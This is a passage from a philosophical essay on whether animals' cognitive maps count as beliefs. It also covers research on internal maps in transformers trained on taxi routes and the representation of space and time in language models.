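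If both runs were off by the same angle, it would be hard to maintain that the signal is an instruction to make one particular movement, as Springle's view might suggest. The mouse would be combining a single estimate of its direction with whichever goal the tone indicated. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could accept that result, since they already allow that a correspondence can explain success. But they would have to argue that an estimate does not count as incorrect even when the mouse uses it to reach several goals and it throws the mouse off by the same angle each time.

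## Whether having a map amounts to having beliefs

If a mouse used the same estimate of its direction to run home for food and to reach a spout for water, it would be combining information about its surroundings with what it wanted at the time. People's beliefs work in much the same way. Someone who believes that the shop closes at six may hurry out or stay in, depending on whether they need milk. But a thing can be right or wrong without being a belief. For example, a street plan is wrong if it still shows a demolished bridge.

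A rat's map might be related to belief in at least three ways:

- The map is a belief, or a collection of beliefs. If the map places food at the end of the passage, that is the rat's belief that there is food there.
- The map feeds beliefs. The rat's belief is a separate state that it forms by drawing on the map, much as a person looks at a street plan and comes to believe that the station is north of the river.
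- The map does the work of a belief without being one. Together with hunger, it sends the rat down the passage, but the rat believes nothing.

To choose between them, we need to know what a creature must have, besides a map that can be wrong, before it believes anything.

### Belief and the idea of a mistake

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought it must have language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out his main argument in two steps:

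1. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it has language.

It follows that animals without language have no beliefs. Davidson also held that a creature without beliefs can't think at all, so he concluded that such animals don't think.

Davidson used the example of surprise to support the claim that believers need the concept of belief. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you will be surprised. He took this to mean that you realise your earlier belief was false, which he thought you couldn't do without some idea of what a belief is.

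Davidson thought that only a creature with language could understand that a belief can be false. Understanding this requires grasping that the world is a certain way whatever anyone believes about it. He thought a creature could learn this only by comparing its own beliefs about something with another creature's, which he called triangulation, and that only creatures with language can attribute beliefs to one another. Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates triangulation with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a wrong response. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but it could never think that it had made a mistake.

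Peter Carruthers replies that surprise doesn't require a thought about one's own beliefs. On his account, a mechanism receives two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is not, and reacts to the conflict by widening the eyes, raising alertness and directing attention to the empty pocket. O'Keefe and Nadel's misplace units would be part of a similar mechanism in the rat, since they fire when what the rat senses at a place conflicts with its map. Michael Tye and John Searle also accept that beliefs must be open to revision, but think a creature can revise its beliefs without knowing that it has them.

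The philosopher Robert Lurz disputes the link with language. People constantly attribute beliefs to dogs from what the dogs do. Even if Davidson is right that we aren't justified in doing this, it is clearly possible. An animal might therefore attribute beliefs to another animal in the same way, and compare them with its own.

Carruthers's reply seems enough to block Davidson's argument. Wondering whether a map is correct is different from correcting it, and may well require language. But Davidson needs every believer to be able to wonder whether their beliefs are correct, and a child can believe that her shoes are by the door, and change her mind when she finds them elsewhere, before she can think about beliefs. In any case, Davidson's argument is about whether a rat can recognise that its map is wrong, not whether the map can be wrong.

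### What the dog believes

Davidson also argued that we can't say what an animal believes. When a dog barks up a tree, we might say it believes that a cat is up there, or that something small and furry has climbed the tallest thing in the garden. Those are different beliefs, and he thought nothing in the dog's behaviour could show which one the dog has. He added that nobody can have a belief about cats without many other true beliefs, such as that cats are animals and that they still exist when out of sight.

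Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, developed a similar worry. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs at that spot. It is natural to say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone there. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the collarbone of a blue whale, and we couldn't explain to him the difference between a real bone and a plastic one covered in flavoured soya. We wouldn't say that a person so hopelessly ignorant had beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying. In outline, the argument is:

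1. We are justified in attributing beliefs to an animal only if we can say what it believes.
2. We can say what a creature believes only if it shares a large background of beliefs with us.
3. Animals don't share such a background with us.
4. Therefore, we are not justified in attributing beliefs to animals.

Davidson concluded that animals have no beliefs, but Stich's argument leaves open that they have beliefs we can't put into words. Stich also set out a case for animal beliefs. When a hungry dog stays out of a room with a bone in it, we may explain this by saying that it expects a shock there, which is how we would explain a person's behaviour. Since people and other animals are related and behave alike in many ways, it would be remarkable if such explanations worked only for people. Stich thought the arguments on both sides left the question moot.

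Armstrong, who held that beliefs are maps, had tried to avoid the problem. He suggested that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we identify what the belief is about but not how the dog thinks of it. The dog has its own concepts, which pick out the same man and door, and psychologists might one day discover them. Stich objected that we don't ordinarily talk about beliefs this way. Suppose Jones believes that the head of department will audit his class, and the people who will audit it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda give birth in captivity. Armstrong's proposal would let us conclude that Jones believes the head of department has seen a panda give birth. Stich allowed that we could invent a way of speaking that followed Armstrong's rule, but he thought our difficulty came from how we assign contents to beliefs, not from ignorance about dogs.

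His problem affects the meaning of a map's markers more than their positions. Researchers can find out where a rat's map places a marker by watching where the rat searches, though they may never find out whether the marker means "food", "pellet" or something we have no word for. To predict which way the rat will run, they need the marker's position more than an exact translation.

### Beliefs by degrees

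Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reply that Davidson and Stich expect more of animal beliefs than we expect of human ones. In an example they borrow from Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This is a good explanation even though Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican. No two people have the same background beliefs, either. We explain what people did two thousand years ago by what they believed, although they knew nothing of modern science. Starzak and Newen argue that if a rough match is good enough when we ascribe beliefs to people, it can be good enough for animals too.

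They also deny that we have to know what an animal believes before we can know that it has beliefs. We can instead look for a pattern in its behaviour. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they smell oleic acid, so we can predict what an ant will do once we know it has detected the smell. By contrast, if Harry believes the sun is shining, he may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer.

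Learning alone is not enough for belief. When a predator comes near its nest, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and lures the predator away. Plovers can learn that a particular person is harmless, but this changes only what sets off the display, and the bird's information about predators remains tied to that one response.

On Starzak and Newen's account, a state is a belief to the extent that it meets three conditions:

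- It is decoupled from any single response, so it can combine with different desires and other information to produce different behaviour.
- It is structured, typically with parts that represent things such as objects, properties or places.
- It is open to revision, so the animal takes in new information, sorts it and adjusts the state to fit.

All of these come in degrees, so an animal's states can be more or less like beliefs. Starzak and Newen's main example is a rat in an eight-armed maze. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. The rat has to combine a kind of food, a place and a time, and it can learn new combinations quickly. Starzak and Newen conclude that it has a belief, although a five-year-old's belief about the same maze would have far more connections.

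Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes another case, Nicola Clayton's finding that scrub jays remember what they have hidden, where and when. If they get hungry within a few hours, they look first for the worms, which they prefer to peanuts. Once the worms have had time to go bad, the jays go to the peanuts instead.

By these standards, a map of the kind O'Keefe and Nadel describe is very like a belief, because it serves many goals, it has parts, and the animal updates it as it explores. A desert ant's running record of its distance from the nest is much less like a belief, because the ant uses it mainly to get home. This gives some support to the claim that maps are beliefs, but only if a belief is an inner state.

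Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers two things. In everyday use, it means an overall way of acting and reacting. Curry's cats, for example, meowed one evening because they believed it was dinner time, although dinner was about an hour and a half away. In cognitive science, a belief may instead be an inner state that causes such behaviour. A rat could believe in the everyday sense that there is food in a passage whether its brain contained a map or a chain of associations. A map would help explain why the rat has this belief without being the belief itself. In the scientific sense, the map could be a belief if it had the right effects.

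### Recombining thoughts

Some philosophers think that beliefs require concepts and that concepts must be freely recombinable. Gareth Evans's standard for this is the generality constraint, which requires that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Camp used the constraint to argue that few animals have thoughts structured the way we ordinarily describe them. For example, a dog that can think it is chasing a cat should also be able to think that a cat is chasing it, but perhaps it can't.

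A map easily passes part of this test. The map of the field has a three-by-three grid and markers for a nest, water and food, and any marker can go in any square. If markers can share a square, there are 9³ = 729 arrangements, and an animal that can represent one of them can presumably represent the rest. But the map can represent only where things are. An animal that feels that a stone is warm and has a map of where the water is might still be unable to represent that the water is warm.

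*Mapping content*, by Ari Schwartz and Nir Fresco, draws on empirical research to give two arguments that cognitive maps are non-conceptual, meaning that an animal can have a map without having concepts for what the map represents. The limits on recombining a map's parts fit this view. But even if Schwartz and Fresco are right, their view rules out maps being beliefs only if every belief is conceptual. José Luis Bermúdez and Hans-Johann Glock have defended beliefs with non-conceptual content, and Starzak and Newen leave the possibility open.

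Even if beliefs have to be conceptual, maps might still contribute to them. Heck argues in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* that a perception can be someone's reason for a belief even if the perception's content is not conceptual. If I look at a cup and conclude that it is yellow, my experience gives me a reason for the belief as well as causing it. A map could also give someone a reason for a belief. For example, someone who comes out of an underground station may have a strong sense that the river is behind them and conclude that they should turn round.

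People can decide that their sense of direction is wrong, for example because a street sign contradicts it, which is some evidence that the belief and the map are separate. Such evidence is harder to find in rats. If a rat runs where its map would lead it, we don't need to suppose that it first formed a belief. We would have some reason to suppose this if the rat could ignore its map because of something it had learned in another way, while the map itself stayed the same.

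### What a map can and can't express

Boyle (2019), in *Mapping the Minds of Others*, describes a "basic map". It has a stock of simple icons and one rule for combining them: the spatial relations between the icons represent the same relations between the things they stand for. Such a map represents locations very well. If it shows Seattle north of Portland and west of Spokane, it also shows Portland south-west of Spokane. Someone who had only a sentence stating the first two relations would have to work out the third.

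But the rule that makes locations easy makes much else difficult or impossible:

| Content | Can a basic map express it? |
|---|---|
| The food is north of the water | Yes |
| There is no food in the north-east corner | Only if a missing marker represents an absence |
| The food is in the north-east or the south-west corner | No, because a marker in each corner would mean there was food in both |
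| There is food somewhere | No, because the marker has to go in a particular place |
| Every ripe fruit is sweet | No, because it is not about where anything is |
| The apple and the leaf are both red | No, because separate icons for "red apple" and "red leaf" don't show that they share a colour |
| The animal by the nest is the one that was at the river | No, because icons don't show which of them stand for the same thing |

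Mapmakers can get round some of these limits by colouring an icon to show the colour of the thing it stands for, or by putting an equals sign between two icons that stand for the same person. Boyle points out that these additions borrow from other kinds of representation and make the map harder to read and update.

Scrub jays seem to need more than a basic map, because where they look depends on how long ago they hid their food. But it is hard to say what they represent. Jonathan Bennett argued in 1964 that an animal without language can't have beliefs about the past or general beliefs, because its behaviour could never express one without the other. A jay that skips its worms seems to need both the belief that it hid them some time ago and the belief that worms go bad after that long. Experimenters can separate the two by teaching the birds that worms keep for longer. If the birds then go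 back to old worms, their general belief has changed but their record of when they hid the worms has not.

### Chrysippus' dog

Reasoning by elimination seems to require representing "or" and "not." In a story attributed to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog following an animal's scent comes to a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the animal took one of the three paths, and not the first or second, so it must have taken the third.

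Michael Rescorla offers another explanation in a collection of essays on animal minds edited by Lurz (2009). He thinks the dog may really be reasoning, but without logic. We can think of the dog as having three cognitive maps, each showing the quarry down a different path, and assigning each a probability. When it finds no scent on one path, it shifts confidence from the map that shows the quarry there to the other two.

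Suppose the dog starts with equal confidence in all three maps. If the quarry took a path, the dog has a 90 per cent chance of smelling it there, and if not, no chance. After finding nothing on two paths, it multiplies its confidence in each of their maps by 0.1, the chance of missing a scent that was there. Its confidence that the quarry took the third path becomes:

1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.83

The dog therefore has good reason to take the third path at once. If it had a cold and would smell the quarry only 30 per cent of the time, the probability that the quarry took the third path would be 1 / (0.7 + 0.7 + 1), or about 0.42, and the dog would have much less reason to skip the last sniff. On the simplest deductive account, the dog treats "not this path" as settled each time it smells nothing, so the cold would make no difference. But someone who thinks the dog uses logic could add that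 it is unsure of its premises, and then both accounts would predict that a dog with a cold is more cautious.

No single map in this model contains an "or" or any equivalent. The dog represents the possibility that the quarry took any of three paths by dividing its confidence among the maps. A set of rival maps serves the same purpose here as an "or", so a defender of logic could reply that it is just an "or" in another form. But it doesn't give the dog an "or" it could use for things unrelated to place. Rescorla's model therefore illustrates how maps could serve the same function as beliefs without being beliefs of the human kind, which have logical form.

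### The case for a mental language in animals

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, argue that a mental language explains more of what psychologists have found than its rivals do, including in animals. They don't require it to resemble English. They list six features that make a system of representation more like a language:

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete parts | We can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest unchanged |
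| Independence of parts and roles | "John" means the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| Predication | A predicate applies to something, and the result is true or false |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Use in inference | The mind can reason with the representation automatically, without words |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for bottles without standing for any particular shape or colour |

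On one view, maps lack full independence of parts and roles, because moving a marker for a tree also changes how the tree is related to everything else on the map. Maps also often, and perhaps always, lack predication on this view. Logical operators are a less clear test, since one could add them to maps. A mind with symbols for "or" and "not" that applied to whole maps could reason "this map or that map; not this map; so that map".

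Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the six features of a mental language tend to occur together, so evidence for one raises the probability of the others, though a mental language need not have all six. Their evidence includes complex reasoning by animals and infants, and automatic thinking in adults. They accept that minds also contain maps, so they disagree only with someone who thinks maps and associations explain everything animals do.

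Some animals show individual features of a mental language. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could classify an object by any of five colours, four shapes and three materials. If he could combine them freely, these twelve categories would let him distinguish 60 kinds of object, which suggests that his representations had discrete parts. Honeybees learned to choose the corridor whose colour matched that of the room they had just left. When the experimenters replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the matching smell, so they had apparently learned something as abstract as "same". Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey argue in Lurz's collection that even bees' navigation and dances are best explained by a mental language.

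These findings make it unlikely that animals think only in basic maps, but they don't yet establish a mental language. The argument for a mental language depends on several features occurring together in one system, and Alex's colours and the bees' corridors are evidence about different features in different species. In the same collection, Camp discusses a claim that baboons have a mental language and warns that researchers too readily assume that any mental representation that isn't a picture must be a sentence.

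Reasoning by elimination is also weaker evidence of logic than it looks. Suppose an animal knows that there is one nut under cup A or B and another under C or D, and then sees that A is empty. A logical animal would choose B, where it is certain to find a nut, over C or D, where its chances are even. But so would an animal that started with four equally likely maps, showing nuts under A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. The empty cup rules out the first two maps, and both of the others show a nut under B. To find out whether the animal has more than maps, we could give it a choice that has nothing to do with place. For example, we could teach it that either red or blue berries are bitter, let it find that the red ones are sweet, and see whether it at once avoids blue berries wherever they grow.

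Another defence of maps appeals to what a brain could compute with them. In *Allocentric navigation is computationally universal*, Piccinini (2026) proves that idealised systems for navigating by maps can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. In one of his proofs, the positions of two movable markers represent two numbers. To add 2 and 3, the system puts one marker two steps along its axis and the other three steps along a second axis. It then repeatedly moves the first marker back a step and the second forward a step until the first is at zero, which leaves the second at 5.

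This answers the objection that a brain equipped only for navigation would be too weak for complex thought. But it concerns unlimited maps and perfect memory, and Piccinini doesn't claim that brains work like this. It also doesn't remove the limits on what a map can express. The marker's distance from zero represents a number only because of a code, and someone could use the same code to make a position stand for "the food is in one of two corners". The markers would then no longer form a map, because their arrangement wouldn't represent the arrangement of anything in the world.

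### Thinking of other minds as maps

Boyle suggests that some animals might think of other animals' beliefs as maps. She is mainly interested in great apes, which seemed to take account of another agent's false belief about where an object was in experiments published in 2016 and 2017. In the 2016 experiment, the apes' eye movements suggested that they expected someone to look for the object in the wrong place. If the apes were attributing a false belief, it might have been a sentence-like thought, but it could equally have been an out-of-date map.

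Boyle imagines two creatures, Nila and Robin. Nila thinks of all beliefs as basic maps. Robin has seen where some food is, and Nila moves it while Robin isn't looking. Nila can predict where Robin will go by keeping a version of the map with the food in its old place. But when Robin gets there and finds nothing, Robin may well still believe that there is food somewhere, and a basic map can't express that. Nila can remove the food from Robin's map, which leaves this belief out, or put it somewhere else, which attributes a belief that Robin may not have.

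The idea that apes think of beliefs as maps would explain a puzzling pattern, though Boyle doesn't claim that they do. Apes seem to pass tests of false belief about location, but experiments suggest they can't represent how a thing looks to someone else. If a cube is green on the ape's side and red on the other, a map can show that someone opposite sees a cube, but not that it looks red to them. Boyle recommends testing whether apes can attribute false beliefs about features other than location. An ape that passed those tests would probably be attributing more than a basic map to others.

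If apes do attribute maps that can be wrong, Davidson's argument has another problem. Apes have no language, but an ape that expects a rival to search the wrong place because the rival's map is out of date already has some idea of a mistake. A sceptic could still say that the ape has only learned that others search where they last saw food. That rule predicts the same behaviour in the simplest tests, and following it doesn't require any idea that the rival's map is wrong.

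## Maps inside artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks are easier to experiment on than mice. Researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them and repeat the same trip. When the network makes a mistake, they can more easily tell whether its map of the layout or its estimate of its own position was wrong.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words, and predicts the next one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a string of tokens, with one token each for the starting intersection, the destination, every move (such as "north" or "south-west") and the end of the trip. The start and end points came from records of real taxi rides,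 but the researchers generated the routes between them from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The training data did not include the map itself. Some models were trained on shortest routes and others on random walks.

The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every move they rated most likely was legal, meaning that a street led that way. But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. Someone who picked columns at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

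Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes to the same destination reach the same intersection, any valid way to continue one is also valid for the other. The model trained on random walks met this condition in only about half of the cases, and the models trained on shortest routes did far worse. The researchers also used the random-walk model to generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and drew a map from them, adding a street whenever a route included a move that no real street allowed. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing above other streets. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

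Detours also led the models to produce invalid routes. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the random-walk model's moves with random legal ones, 74 per cent of its rides were still valid. When they instead used the legal moves that the model rated least likely, only 51 per cent were. The models trained on shortest routes failed every time.

When we draw a map from a model's routes, the same problem arises as with the rat. We may be unable to tell an error in the map's layout from an error in the model's estimate of the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at an intersection where streets run only north and south, but the model places it one block away, where a street also runs east. If the model then outputs "east", anyone who assumes it has located the taxi correctly will draw a street running east from the taxi's actual intersection, although the model's own map may contain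 no such street.

Vafa and colleagues tried to rule out occasional slips as the cause of the map's errors. They took correct routes, changed moves at random as often as the model made errors, and drew a new map, which was much closer to the real one. But a random change to one move leaves the rest of the route correct, whereas a model that has lost track of its position may go on to make several moves that would be correct from a different place. The comparison is therefore evidence against random slips, but much weaker evidence against errors of position.

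### Reading and moving the taxi's position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal states of the model trained on random walks. At each of its 48 layers, the model represents each token by 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged these numbers over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which left a kind of signature for that intersection. To find where the model placed the taxi on a new ride, they checked which signature best matched the model's current state. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this gave the right answer on at least 90 per cent of visits.

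That shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the encoded position. Suppose the taxi has just reached an intersection one move south of its destination, so the correct move is north. The researchers subtract that intersection's signature and add the signature of the intersection one move west of the destination. If the model uses the signature as its position estimate, it should now output "east".

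The edit worked in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. The model never made that move without the edit, and made it only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the signatures of random intersections. They then tested 4,202 intersections in nearly 25,000 scenes. The edit redirected the next move in at least one scene for 99.3 per cent of intersections, and in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 per cent. The second figure is more informative because a single success could be luck.

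A map also has to contain the streets. The researchers inserted the signature of one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which signature grew most. For 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets, it was the signature of the intersection where the street really leads, and for 93.3 per cent that signature was in the top five out of 4,516. In a separate test, they fitted a simple formula to predict the next intersection from the model's state during ordinary rides. It was right 89.2 per cent of the time, even for starting intersections left out of the fitting.

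Exploitation in Shea's sense requires a system to use the relations between its internal states. Beckmann and colleagues think their edits to the taxi's position show this, but the edits alone don't establish it. A model could have a separate list of legal moves for each signature, just as a rat could learn to press a lever whenever one place cell fired. The street test is better evidence, because in it a signature and a move together produce another signature. The model also seems to need this relation to keep track of the taxi. When the researchers erased the positions it had encoded earlier in a ride of about 30 moves, they could identify the current intersection only 14.8 per cent of the time, down from 99.8 per cent. Erasing the record of earlier moves made almost no difference. So the model updates a running estimate of the taxi's position rather than working it out afresh from the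 whole list of moves. This is much like path integration in animals, except that the model's update depends on where the streets go.

To reach a destination, the model uses both its knowledge of the streets and a signal for the direction of its goal, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed this signal, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the model reached distant destinations on only 23 per cent of rides, down from 94 per cent.

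### The right layout and the wrong position

If the map is so good, the illegal moves need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found it in the strength of the position signal. The model packs its 4,516 signatures into a small space, in which about 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variation, so the signatures overlap. The average angle between a signature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. A signal of strength *s* for the true intersection therefore also registers at the neighbour with strength

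*s* × cos 48° ≈ 0.67*s*

The true intersection leads by only 0.33*s*. When *s* is 509, the strength to which the researchers restored weak signals, the lead is about 168. When *s* is 244, a typical strength in one common kind of failure, the lead is about 81, so about half as much noise can put the wrong intersection ahead.

The signal weakens mainly on unusual rides. In training, the destination was typically nine moves from the start, but in the test that produced the strange map it was typically 32. The researchers' own test rides also include more states in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These states make up 5.4 per cent of the test rides, compared with 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides, but they account for 57 per cent of the illegal moves on the test rides.

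| Share of illegal moves | What had happened to the position signal |
|---|---|
| 29% | So weak that an unrelated intersection's signature was strongest |
| 25% | Weak enough for an overlapping signature to be strongest |
| 24% | The right signature was strongest, but others added their own legal moves |
| 16% | Noisy, while another signal was prompting the model to give up |
| 6% | No clear fault: the procedure picked a very unlikely move by chance |

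Illegal moves are rare enough that the model's position estimate is nearly always good. The model made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of test rides. If every ride had 60 moves, one illegal move in about 675 would produce that figure. But each illegal move adds a false street to a map drawn from the outputs, and there were thousands of rides.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers induced the error deliberately by pushing the position signal towards a wrong intersection on 400 rides that were going well. With the strongest push, the model's top-ranked move became illegal 48 per cent of the time, and every one of those illegal moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. We should expect this if the model had the street layout right but the taxi's position wrong. Some mice stimulated with lasers seemed to make the same kind of mistake, but the experimenters could not rule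 out that the lasers had triggered a practised response.

The model can make a legal move even when its estimate of its position is wrong, so here too a successful move doesn't prove that the estimate was correct. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar signatures, so the model usually confuses places where the same moves are possible. It can then use its record of recent positions to recover.

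Repairing the signal improved the model's performance but did not make it perfect. When the researchers added the correct signature after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on the hardest detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, and the score on the test with two routes to one intersection rose from 0.52 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Either the repair was too crude, since it acted at only one layer, or the model has other weaknesses.

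The two-routes test seems to have misled people about where the model went wrong. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the model placed the taxi at the correct shared intersection in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved only the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

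Vafa and colleagues may still have been right about their other models. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard, and they recovered the correct next intersection for only 23.5 per cent of moves. This model still found the true shortest route on 97 per cent of ordinary trips. A readout trained by Vafa and colleagues found the taxi's position in 91 per cent of test examples, so how poor the model's map looks depends partly on the method. But if its map is as poor as the newer tests suggest, very good navigation on familiar kinds of trip is as unreliable a guide to whether a model has a map as occasional bad navigation is.

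Better training can improve the behaviour further. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new models on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. They trained one model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. It completed 95 per cent of rides with random detours, compared with 85 per cent for a model trained to predict only moves, and the map drawn from its routes had far fewer false streets. Beckmann and colleagues tested small models trained in these two ways and found that the extra task improved the encoding of streets in particular, which makes sense because the streets determine which position follows from each move.

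### When a model of the world counts as learned

People in artificial intelligence often call a structure like the taxi model's map a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", try to make the term precise. They require some aspect of the world to be readable from the network's internal state by a simple rule, usually a weighted sum. Without that restriction, a complicated enough rule might do all the work itself. They then add three conditions:

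- The model of the world is learned if no equally simple rule could read the same thing directly from the network's input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple rule could read it from the output, so that the task did not make it inevitable.
- It is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way it predicts.

The taxi model does well on all three. Vafa and colleagues could read the taxi's position only 10 per cent of the time in an untrained network of the same kind, so the trained model's higher accuracy comes from training. The legal moves alone don't determine the position, because the 4,516 intersections share only 104 sets of legal moves, an average of about 43 intersections per set. Editing the position represented in the network changes the model's next move.

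These conditions concern how a network works rather than how well it performs, a deliberate contrast with the approach of Vafa and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a giant lookup table, but it would be unhelpful to say that the program had a model of the game. The definition covers only the state of the world, not the results of actions, so it leaves out the streets in the taxi model, which connect each position and move to the next position.

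### Places and dates in language models

It is harder to establish whether a language model has a map, since it learns from text on many subjects, while the taxi model learned from millions of routes through one city. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map in Llama-2, a family of language models. They entered the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They then tested the probe on places they had left out of the fitting.

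The researchers scored the probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the year historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. When they plotted the predictions, they got a recognisable map of the world.

A high score can hide a lack of detail. Imagine two countries whose centres lie at latitudes 10 and 50, each with one city two degrees north of the centre and one two degrees south. The cities are at 8, 12, 48 and 52, and their average latitude is 30. A probe that knew only which country each city was in would guess 10 or 50 and be wrong by two degrees every time. Its score would be:

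1 − (4 × 2²) / (22² + 18² + 18² + 22²) = 1 − 16/1616 ≈ 0.99

A language model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn where each country is. The probe would then score almost perfectly, even if it couldn't show which of two cities in the same country is further north. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves, so they fitted probes with all places from one country left out and tested them on that country. The probes did worse, but still much better than chance. They tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the rest of the world but not in the right spot.

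Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared two smaller language models with static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near, and it stays the same in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name, with no network to process the name, gave scores between 0.50 and 0.59. The vectors for places further east were more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors for places further south were more similar to the one for "dengue".

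Vectors for the correct Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, scored 0.79, while the smallest Llama-2 model scored about 0.9 on the same places. Guessing from each place's true country alone would have scored about 0.96, and that model was poor at ordering places within a country. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average.

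The language model was still much more precise. Half of its guesses were within about 760 kilometres of the place, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the Wikipedia vectors. It also retained a modest amount of information about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't show whether a model has an internal map or a record of which words go together, so language models may still have internal maps.

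Whether the language model has made an error depends on what its internal state represents. A probe might place Marseille in the middle of France. If the state produced by "Marseille" represents only that the city is in France, the probe's estimate is wrong but the model is not. If the state represents a position, the model itself may misplace the city by several hundred kilometres.

Li and colleagues had already doubted whether Gurnee and Tegmark's result showed a learned world model, because counts of which words appear together contain rough geographical information before any network processes them. Gurnee and Tegmark also had some causal evidence. When they fixed a single neuron's activity at different values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book were released. This shows that a date signal affects the output, but not that the model uses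 a timeline or a map.

### Contact only with text

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn what words mean. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages along an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then starts replying in place of one of them. Its answers may sound sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" to one.

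A structural correspondence might provide the missing connection. If the relations between a model's internal states match the relations between cities, perhaps the states can represent the cities even though the model has never had contact with one. Williams argues that the match alone is not enough. The way people write about cities partly matches the cities' layout, so a model might rely only on patterns in the writing and match the world as a side effect. A correspondence gives the model's states content about the world only if the model exploits it.

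Williams separates exploitation into two questions. The first is whether the relations between internal states affect what the model does next. In one experiment he describes, adding the same list of numbers to a model's internal state turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the result suggests that the model sometimes uses the relation between a country and its capital, not just a separate fact about each country.

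The other question is whether the model succeeds because those relations match the world. The answer depends on the model's task, which Williams looks for in its training, as Shea looks for an animal's tasks in evolution and learning. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people will write.

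A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, and this training rewards a false continuation if the text continues that way. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Raters mark down false answers, so the truth of the answers helps shape the model's behaviour. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving true answers, even if it deals only in text. He adds that a model trained only to predict text might still represent the world as a step towards predicting what people write about it.

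This is a good reply to the claim that models without direct contact with the world can't represent it, but it doesn't show that any particular model does. Williams proposes a way to test whether one does. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital, so patterns in text don't always match the facts. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to match either the facts or the patterns in text more closely, and see which adjustment helps the model more at its task.

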